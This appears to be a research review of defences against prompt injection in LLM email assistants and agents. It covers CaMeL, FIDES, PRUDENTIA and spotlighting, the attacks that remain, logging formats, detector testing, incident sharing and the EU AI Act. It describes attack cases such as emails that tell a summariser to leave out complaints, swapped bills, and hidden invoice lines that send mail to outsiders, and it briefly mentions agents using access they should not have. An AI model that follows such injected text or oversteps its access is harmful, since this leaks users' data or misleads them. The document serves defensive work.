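| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can then do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but any instruction the user overlooked in the email also becomes trusted. The experiments assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so they did not measure how often a tired user would choose wrongly.

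On WASP, a test that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals. However, the tasks suited PRUDENTIA unusually well because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read what strangers had written.

Spotlighting, which Microsoft offers as an option in Foundry, relies on the model to respect a boundary that the technique does not enforce. The developer can mark outside text instead of re-encoding it, for example by putting a chosen character between all the words of an email, and tell the model never to follow instructions in the marked text. Marks throughout the text are harder to imitate than a single line saying where the email begins and ends.

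Spotlighting is easy to add to an existing assistant, and the planner can still read the email and respond to what it finds. But the attacker's instruction reaches a model that has tools, and the model may still follow it. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting in earlier tests on AgentDojo. Spotlighting is therefore better used alongside limits on the agent's actions than in place of them.

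### What a platform can supply and what the service must write

The machinery of CaMeL and FIDES fits the five conditions for a default better than an injection detector does. The interpreter provides a single place to enforce a rule, and it can check labels without judging whether a text looks hostile. The rule itself is harder to standardise:

| Part | What a platform can supply | What the service has to decide |
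|---|---|---|
| Labels | Code that attaches and combines them, and labels based on file permissions and verified senders | Which of its own records an outsider can change |
| Enforcement | A check before every tool call | Which of its tools have serious consequences |
| Isolated execution | A quarantined model without tools | Which answers from that model may influence an action |
| Policies | A cautious starting set, such as asking before sending data to anyone who could not already read it | Which exceptions its users need |

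A mail platform could, for example, treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues did. That is a sensible start for private correspondence, but a support team may have to forward customers' complaints to a repair firm that did not receive the original emails, and the platform cannot tell whether the customers agreed to that. If the team adds an exception for the firm, someone has to remove it when the contract ends.

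Tool suppliers also have to specify in each tool's description exactly what the tool returns, because CaMeL's planner writes code to handle the output before seeing it. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these specifications to both of their benchmarks. Each tool needs this done only once, so a platform could do it for the tools it provides.

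Some rules concern a whole task instead of a single action. A security team might require an agent to get the incident team's approval before disconnecting a computer, and to close every ticket it opens. CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so it would detect a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long analysis. For the same reason, it has no natural way to express the rule about tickets.

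*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. The system turns the plan into a diagram of its possible states, and a model checker examines every path through the diagram for violations. If a path leads to a disconnection without approval, the system describes that path to the planner, which can insert the missing step. The system simplifies loops to keep the diagram finite, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. A platform could supply the checker, but the security team would still have to decide who must approve each action.

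### Attacks that remain

An attacker can falsify a summary without making the agent take any other action. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. FIDES keeps the instruction from the planner, but the quarantined model may follow it, and the user then receives an empty summary of the inbox. A more selective attacker could have the model leave out one complaint or reverse a recommendation. The agent has sent nothing to the wrong person, so a policy may have no violation to detect. A stricter policy could refuse to pass on any text derived from untrusted mail, but the assistant then could not summarise mail at all.

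An attacker can also ask for the same kind of action as the user. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can explicitly endorse untrusted data. It solved about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successes came from a task in which the user told the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. CaMeL's designers had already said that their system was not meant to stop such attacks. With endorsement switched off, the agent resisted the attack but failed legitimate tasks of the same kind.

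Attackers can sometimes choose between steps that a plan already contains. If the plan calls for a refund when a complaint is justified and an apology otherwise, an attacker can get the refund by making a false complaint. CaMeL guarantees only that the complaint cannot add a third step.

Both systems also treat the user, the planner and the tools' own code as trustworthy, so they don't protect against a user who attacks the service directly or against malicious instructions in a tool's description. They also wouldn't help much if the planner had a backdoor that an ordinary-looking request could trigger, because the planner writes the steps, though a policy might still block some of the resulting actions.

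The label tracking can also leak information. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" if a customer's balance is low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the program changes it. If the flag stays at "yes", it reveals that the balance is high, yet the program may send it to anyone. FIDES is not designed to stop such leaks, because doing so would block too many useful tasks. Garby and colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof that it tracks these flows. Its guarantee depends on correct labels, however, and weakens wherever a plan endorses untrusted data.

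### Structural limits or layers of detectors

Willison argues that only limits of this kind deserve trust. A filter that catches 99% of attacks earns "a failing grade" in security, he writes, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will get through at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The best evidence for his position is the finding by Nasr, Carlini and others that adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. Kolluri and colleagues cite this finding as a reason not to rely on such defences in critical applications.

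The opposing view is that several imperfect layers can reduce the risk enough for many services. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling recommends layered controls, including structural ones, and describes the remaining risk as an expected property of systems whose behaviour varies, "not a failure of engineering". An operator can add filters and a well-trained model to an existing assistant without writing any policies, and the assistant can still carry out tasks that depend on what it reads.

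The results for the newest models may be the strongest evidence for this view. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, and Claude Fable 5 followed 1.5%. An operator who looked only at these figures might not accept a loss of 13 percentage points in completed tasks. But the attacks did not adapt to the models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as immunity. They cite a large test in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every leading model covered. Even for attacks like those in the benchmark, no successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At the 100 attacks a day assumed earlier for the email service, a rate of 0.4% would mean one success every two or three days.

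Kolluri and colleagues also dispute the usual way of measuring how much protection limits an agent's usefulness. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that worked entirely alone with an unprotected agent that could take any action without approval. Few companies would let the unprotected agent send money unsupervised, so in practice it would have to keep asking for permission. Compared with an agent that asks before every consequential action, PRUDENTIA completed more than twice as many tasks by itself. This comparison is persuasive for an agent that makes payments or changes software. It is less persuasive for an assistant whose actions are minor and easy to reverse, because its operator may not require approval.

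The evidence favours structural limits wherever one success would do serious harm and an attacker can keep trying. A company that lets an agent send confidential files should not rely on a detector to keep them from the wrong recipients. For an assistant that sorts newsletters into folders, a detector is probably enough, since a mistake wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. Detectors are also useful when an attack involves no action for a policy to check. If an email contains an instruction to leave a complaint out of the assistant's summary, a detector may flag the instruction, and a link from the summary to each original message gives the user a chance to notice the omission.

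## Shared logs, tests and legal duties

A company protecting an assistant can choose among many detectors and several ways to limit what the model can do, but it will struggle to compare them because their developers record different events and test on different data. A platform choosing one to switch on for every customer has the same problem.

### A minimal record of one event

Suppose the email assistant reads the supplier's invoice with the hidden line and then tries to send mail to a new address. A record like this would let an analyst reconstruct what happened:

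```
caller:     account 7f3a, session 20
model:      requested mail-large; answered by mail-large-2026-08
input 1:    system prompt, version 14, written by the company
input 2:    request typed by the user
input 3:    email 8812, from an outside sender, fetched by the mail tool
tool call:  send_email, to a new outside address
detector:   injection-filter 3.2, score 0.41, threshold 0.60
decision:   asked the user, who refused
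```

The service should record the detector's version with each score, because a score of 0.41 may mean something different after retraining. It should store the score even when the detector raises no alarm, so that the company can later work out what a lower threshold would have caught.

Two open projects define common names for such fields. Developers use OpenTelemetry mainly to find faults and delays in their software, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a call to a language model. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which AWS and the software company Splunk announced in 2022, is a common format for security events. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI, according to *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations*. lmodel's *Class*, an independent rendering of the schema, shows that developers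 can attach these fields to records of interface calls, data-store use and program activity. OCSF also has an event for a detector's alert, which Query's *Detection Finding* describes, and fields for the action a security control took, which Tenzir's *Security Control* lists.

| Field | OpenTelemetry's record of a model call | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Conversation identifier, but no account | Client application and session identifier; the surrounding event can name the account |
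| Model version | Model requested and model that answered | Model and its provider |
| Origin of each input | Role of each message, if the developer records messages | One role for the message |
| Tool calls | Details appear in the optional message text | Separate events |
| Detector's score and version | No dedicated field, though a separate event for evaluation results could hold a score | Separate alert, with a confidence level |
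| Decision | Only the reason the model stopped | Action taken, outcome and alert flag |

Both formats are weakest at recording where the input came from. OpenTelemetry gives the role "tool" both to an email that the mail tool fetched and to a record from the company's own database. If the user pastes the same email into the chat, its role becomes "user". OCSF's roles, as lmodel lists them, include user, tool, agent and retriever, but they describe a component's function, not who wrote the text. An analyst needs to know whether an outsider could have written each part of the input. The trusted and untrusted labels in FIDES record this, so a service that already uses them could copy them into its log.

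A detector's score is also hard to share. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* describes a security product that exports alerts in OCSF with fields for severity and confidence, but high confidence may not mean the same thing from one detector to another. An attack that scores below the threshold produces no alert, so its score has no obvious place in an alert record.

OpenTelemetry's fields may still change. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The maintainers also tell developers of older recording tools not to switch to newer field names by default. Two services can therefore both follow the conventions but produce logs too different for a single detection rule to work on both. The maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together, which may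 eventually reduce the need to translate between the two formats.

Even a complete record depends on what the provider reports. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because many companies offer models through the same interface. None of the standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues compared requires a provider to let customers verify which model handled a request.

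### What the logs reveal about people

The text of prompts, answers and tool calls is the most sensitive part of the log. OpenTelemetry does not record this text unless a developer enables it, and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. OCSF's description of a message, as lmodel shows it, has fields for the message's length in tokens and details such as the application and session, but none for its text.

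Token counts are safer to keep but much less informative. VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*, a guest article, suggests that a sudden rise in the count could reveal an unusually large hidden prompt. But a long newsletter would cause the same rise, and the single hidden line in the invoice would hardly change the count.

Other fields can also identify people. A session identifier links everything one person asked, and a file name such as "biopsy results" reveals private information even without the file's contents. The company could replace account names with random codes, but it has to keep a list matching codes to names if it wants to warn affected users.

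A hash of each input would let the company find other copies of an attack without storing the text. But anyone who can guess a short message can check the guess by computing its hash. A secret key prevents this, but two companies with different keys will get different hashes and cannot tell that they received the same attack. To compare attacks, they have to share a key or some of the text.

Uber has released parts of a system that reconstructs an agent's activity from the prompt to the tool calls and their results. Tarre (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules* that the system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Keeping such detailed records on this scale is evidently practical, at least for a large company monitoring its own staff, but a service that handles customers' private mail has more reason to record less.

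### A test that a buyer could demand

Common logs show how a detector behaves after a company has bought it. To choose one, the buyer needs a test that makes suppliers' figures comparable. It could have four parts:

1. **Unfamiliar sources.** The supplier lists the datasets it used in training, and the tester takes both attacks and harmless text from other sources. The tester keeps them private and replaces them regularly.
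2. **A fixed false-positive rate.** The tester sets the threshold on one sample of harmless traffic, for example at one false alarm in 10,000, and measures the detector on another sample with that threshold unchanged.
3. **An adaptive tester.** Someone who knows how the detector works tries to get past it, with a stated amount of time and number of attempts.
4. **Separate results for each type of service.** The supplier reports both error rates for, say, a mail assistant, a coding agent and a security team's assistant, with no average across them.

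The adaptive tester should also try to cause false alarms. In a guide to judging the severity of attacks on machine learning, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned that an attacker could overwhelm administrators with false alerts that look real. A competitor might, for example, add suspicious phrases to a shared web page so that customers' assistants refuse to read it.

The second part takes a lot of traffic but little labour. As explained earlier, a detector that raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs has a false-positive rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If it raises five false alarms, the limit rises to about 10.5/n, so the tester needs

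n = 10.5 / 0.0001 = 105,000

harmless inputs to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. The email service handles that many requests in under three hours. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, and every false alarm is by definition among the flagged inputs, so a person has to read only those.

Measuring the detection rate takes much more work, because someone has to collect or write the attacks. With 200 attacks, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The uncertainty is larger if one person wrote all the attacks, since they probably resemble one another. The buyer also needs a separate set of attacks for each type of service.

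Current tests meet some of these demands:

| Test | Unfamiliar sources | False-positive rate fixed first | Adaptive attacks | Separate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* | Yes | No | No | By dataset |
| Biswas's *Confidently Wrong* | Yes | Yes, at 1% | No | By source of text |
| Shire and Kim's *PIDS-Bench* | Partly | No | No | By kind of prompt and subject |
| AgentDojo | Depends on the detector's training data | No; it measures completed tasks instead | Only if the tester adds them | By four simulated settings |

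Biswas comes closest, but a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day for the email service. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks, but as a study of how defences fail, not as a regular test for buyers. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences against attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and found full adaptive tests for only five, partial ones for seven and none for eight. Their two reviewers agreed less often on this question than on any other, so the exact split is uncertain.

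Free tools reduce the cost of testing. Tarre mentions Garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks, and several Microsoft tools, including one that turns past incidents into repeatable tests. A company can run such tests after every update to check that old attacks still fail, but the tests do not replace a person who studies the detector and looks for new attacks.

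### Sharing techniques and incidents

Testers need to know what attackers do, but few can learn enough from attacks on their own service. ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, describes attack techniques against AI systems. It gives each technique an ID, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, so that companies can report the same kind of attack in the same way.

The numbers help only if people use them consistently. Microsoft's security guidance for Azure gives prompt injection the number AML.T0011 in its advice on content filtering and AML.T0051 in its advice on system prompts. It also gives two numbers for poisoned training data. An analyst who searched a shared collection of incidents for one number would miss every report filed under the other.

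A company cannot use a catalogue of techniques to find out which attacks are happening now. In October 2024, MITRE started a scheme through which organisations can submit reports of AI incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed another, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft, under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone affected, look for controls that repeatedly failed and publish advice, and could also publish detection rules and reusable tests. No single supplier would control the findings.

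The Linux Foundation, which published the proposal, said there was no "broadly adopted" framework for sharing such failures in confidence. MITRE's scheme already existed, so whether the claim is right depends on how many organisations use it. SAFE will face the same difficulty persuading companies to contribute, because a company that reports an incident spends staff time and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others.

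Shared detection rules would probably work well against copied attacks, such as the injections on the web that came from a few dozen templates. They would be less effective against a malicious invoice written for one company. Attackers may also join an exchange or read its published rules, so members would have to limit who sees the details of some attacks.

### Identifiers for flaws without a patch

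In ordinary software, information about flaws is shared through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. An administrator can look up the identifier, see which versions of a product have the flaw and install the corrected one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that this system does not suit AI agents. He argued that when a model finds and uses access it should not have, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish.

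That is true of some flaws but not all:

| Flaw | What an identifier could refer to | When the flaw is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader can run an attacker's code | Affected versions of PyTorch | Users install version 2.6 |
| EchoLeak let an email extract data from Copilot | The service and the route the data took | Microsoft changes its own servers |
| A published model contains a backdoor | The hash of the model file | Repositories withdraw the file and services replace it |
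| A model sometimes follows injected instructions | The model version, its settings and a set of test inputs | No agreed point |

The first flaw fits the CVE system exactly. EchoLeak also received a CVE identifier, although customers had no patch to install. The identifier covers one attack route through Copilot, not Copilot's general susceptibility to injected instructions. A backdoored model resembles a malicious program, so a public list of hashes could help companies find copies of it, but changing any byte of the file would change its hash.

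Krell's argument is strongest for the last row. Suppose an injection works in 12 of 200 attempts on one version of a model and in 2 of 200 on the next. The provider has reduced the risk from about 6% to 1% but has not removed it, and an attacker might restore the old rate by rewording the injection. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

An identifier for this kind of flaw would be more useful if it referred to a repeatable test rather than a corrected version. Each provider could then publish its success rate on that test for every new model. The test inputs would have to stay private, or providers could train their models to resist those inputs without fixing the general weakness.

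Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. These reports could show both which limits work and which fail. But only a company that records failed attempts can report them, so the reports would mostly cover companies that already monitor their agents well.

### What laws and standards require

Companies might adopt common logs and tests if the law required them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to defend machine-learning systems. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not specify a detector, a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-positive rate. The measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the company that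 puts the system on the market chooses them and must justify them.

The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would normally include a recruiter's system for scoring CVs but not a spam filter. Zhou and colleagues note that Article 55 separately requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to carry out adversarial testing and provide cybersecurity protection. A small company that builds an email assistant on such a model might benefit from the provider's tests without having this duty itself.

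The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the records for at least six months. For most systems, it does not specify which fields the records must contain, so a company could comply without recording the origin of each input or the detector's score.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the one on AI cybersecurity. Once the Commission has approved a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The cybersecurity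 standard could set particular tests for meeting Article 15's general requirements, or again leave each company to choose its own.

ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a standard, EN 304 223. According to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*, its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, and ETSI lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks the standard addresses. The standard is a baseline for managing security and does not prescribe one detector for every service. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards, so following ETSI's does not by itself establish compliance with Article 15.

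In the United States, NIST proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. NIST maintains a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, and an overlay selects and adapts the ones that suit a particular kind of system, such as a single agent or a fine-tuned model. Many of the controls leave details for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a log. An overlay can therefore require monitoring without specifying what counts as an attack or how many false alarms are acceptable. Private companies can use the overlays voluntarily, though a customer may require them in a contract.

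| | Does it demand a specific protection? | Who chooses? | Who has to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, but it names several kinds of attack | Provider of the high-risk system | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | It sets baseline requirements, not one detector | Developers and operators | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
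| NIST's overlays | They select controls but leave details open | Each organisation | Private companies only by choice or contract |

A platform's own advice can be stricter than its defaults. Microsoft rates layered content filtering as "must have" and recommends spotlighting as part of another control with the same rating. But in its Foundry platform, document scanning and spotlighting are off until a customer turns them on.

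### Who pays for the errors

None of these documents puts a monetary value on a missed attack or a false alarm. Under Article 15, the provider pays for protection and may be fined if that protection is inadequate, but users lose time whenever the system blocks harmless work. ETSI's standard and NIST's overlays leave it to contracts and other laws to determine who bears the losses.

This division affects which detector a company will choose. Suppose the email service, with a million requests a day and 100 attacks, is considering two detectors. A missed attack costs users $200 on average, and a false alarm costs them $0.50 of their time:

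| | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Cost of missed attacks | Cost of false alarms | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 1% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Detector B | 70% | 0.01% | $6,000 | $50 | $6,050 |

Although the totals are almost equal, a company that must compensate the victims of attacks will prefer detector A, and one that mainly fears losing annoyed customers will prefer detector B. A platform that loses no money from either kind of error has little reason to measure them, and may leave the filter off to avoid complaints.

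A buyer could put both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in its contract, but the detection rate is harder to enforce. The buyer can count false alarms by checking what the detector flagged, and could claim a refund if there were too many. That check doesn't reveal missed attacks, so the supplier could fall far short of the promised detection rate without the buyer noticing. A contract that penalised only false alarms would encourage the supplier to raise the detector's threshold and miss more attacks. To prevent this, the buyer has to keep paying someone to attack the service and record how many attacks the detector flags.
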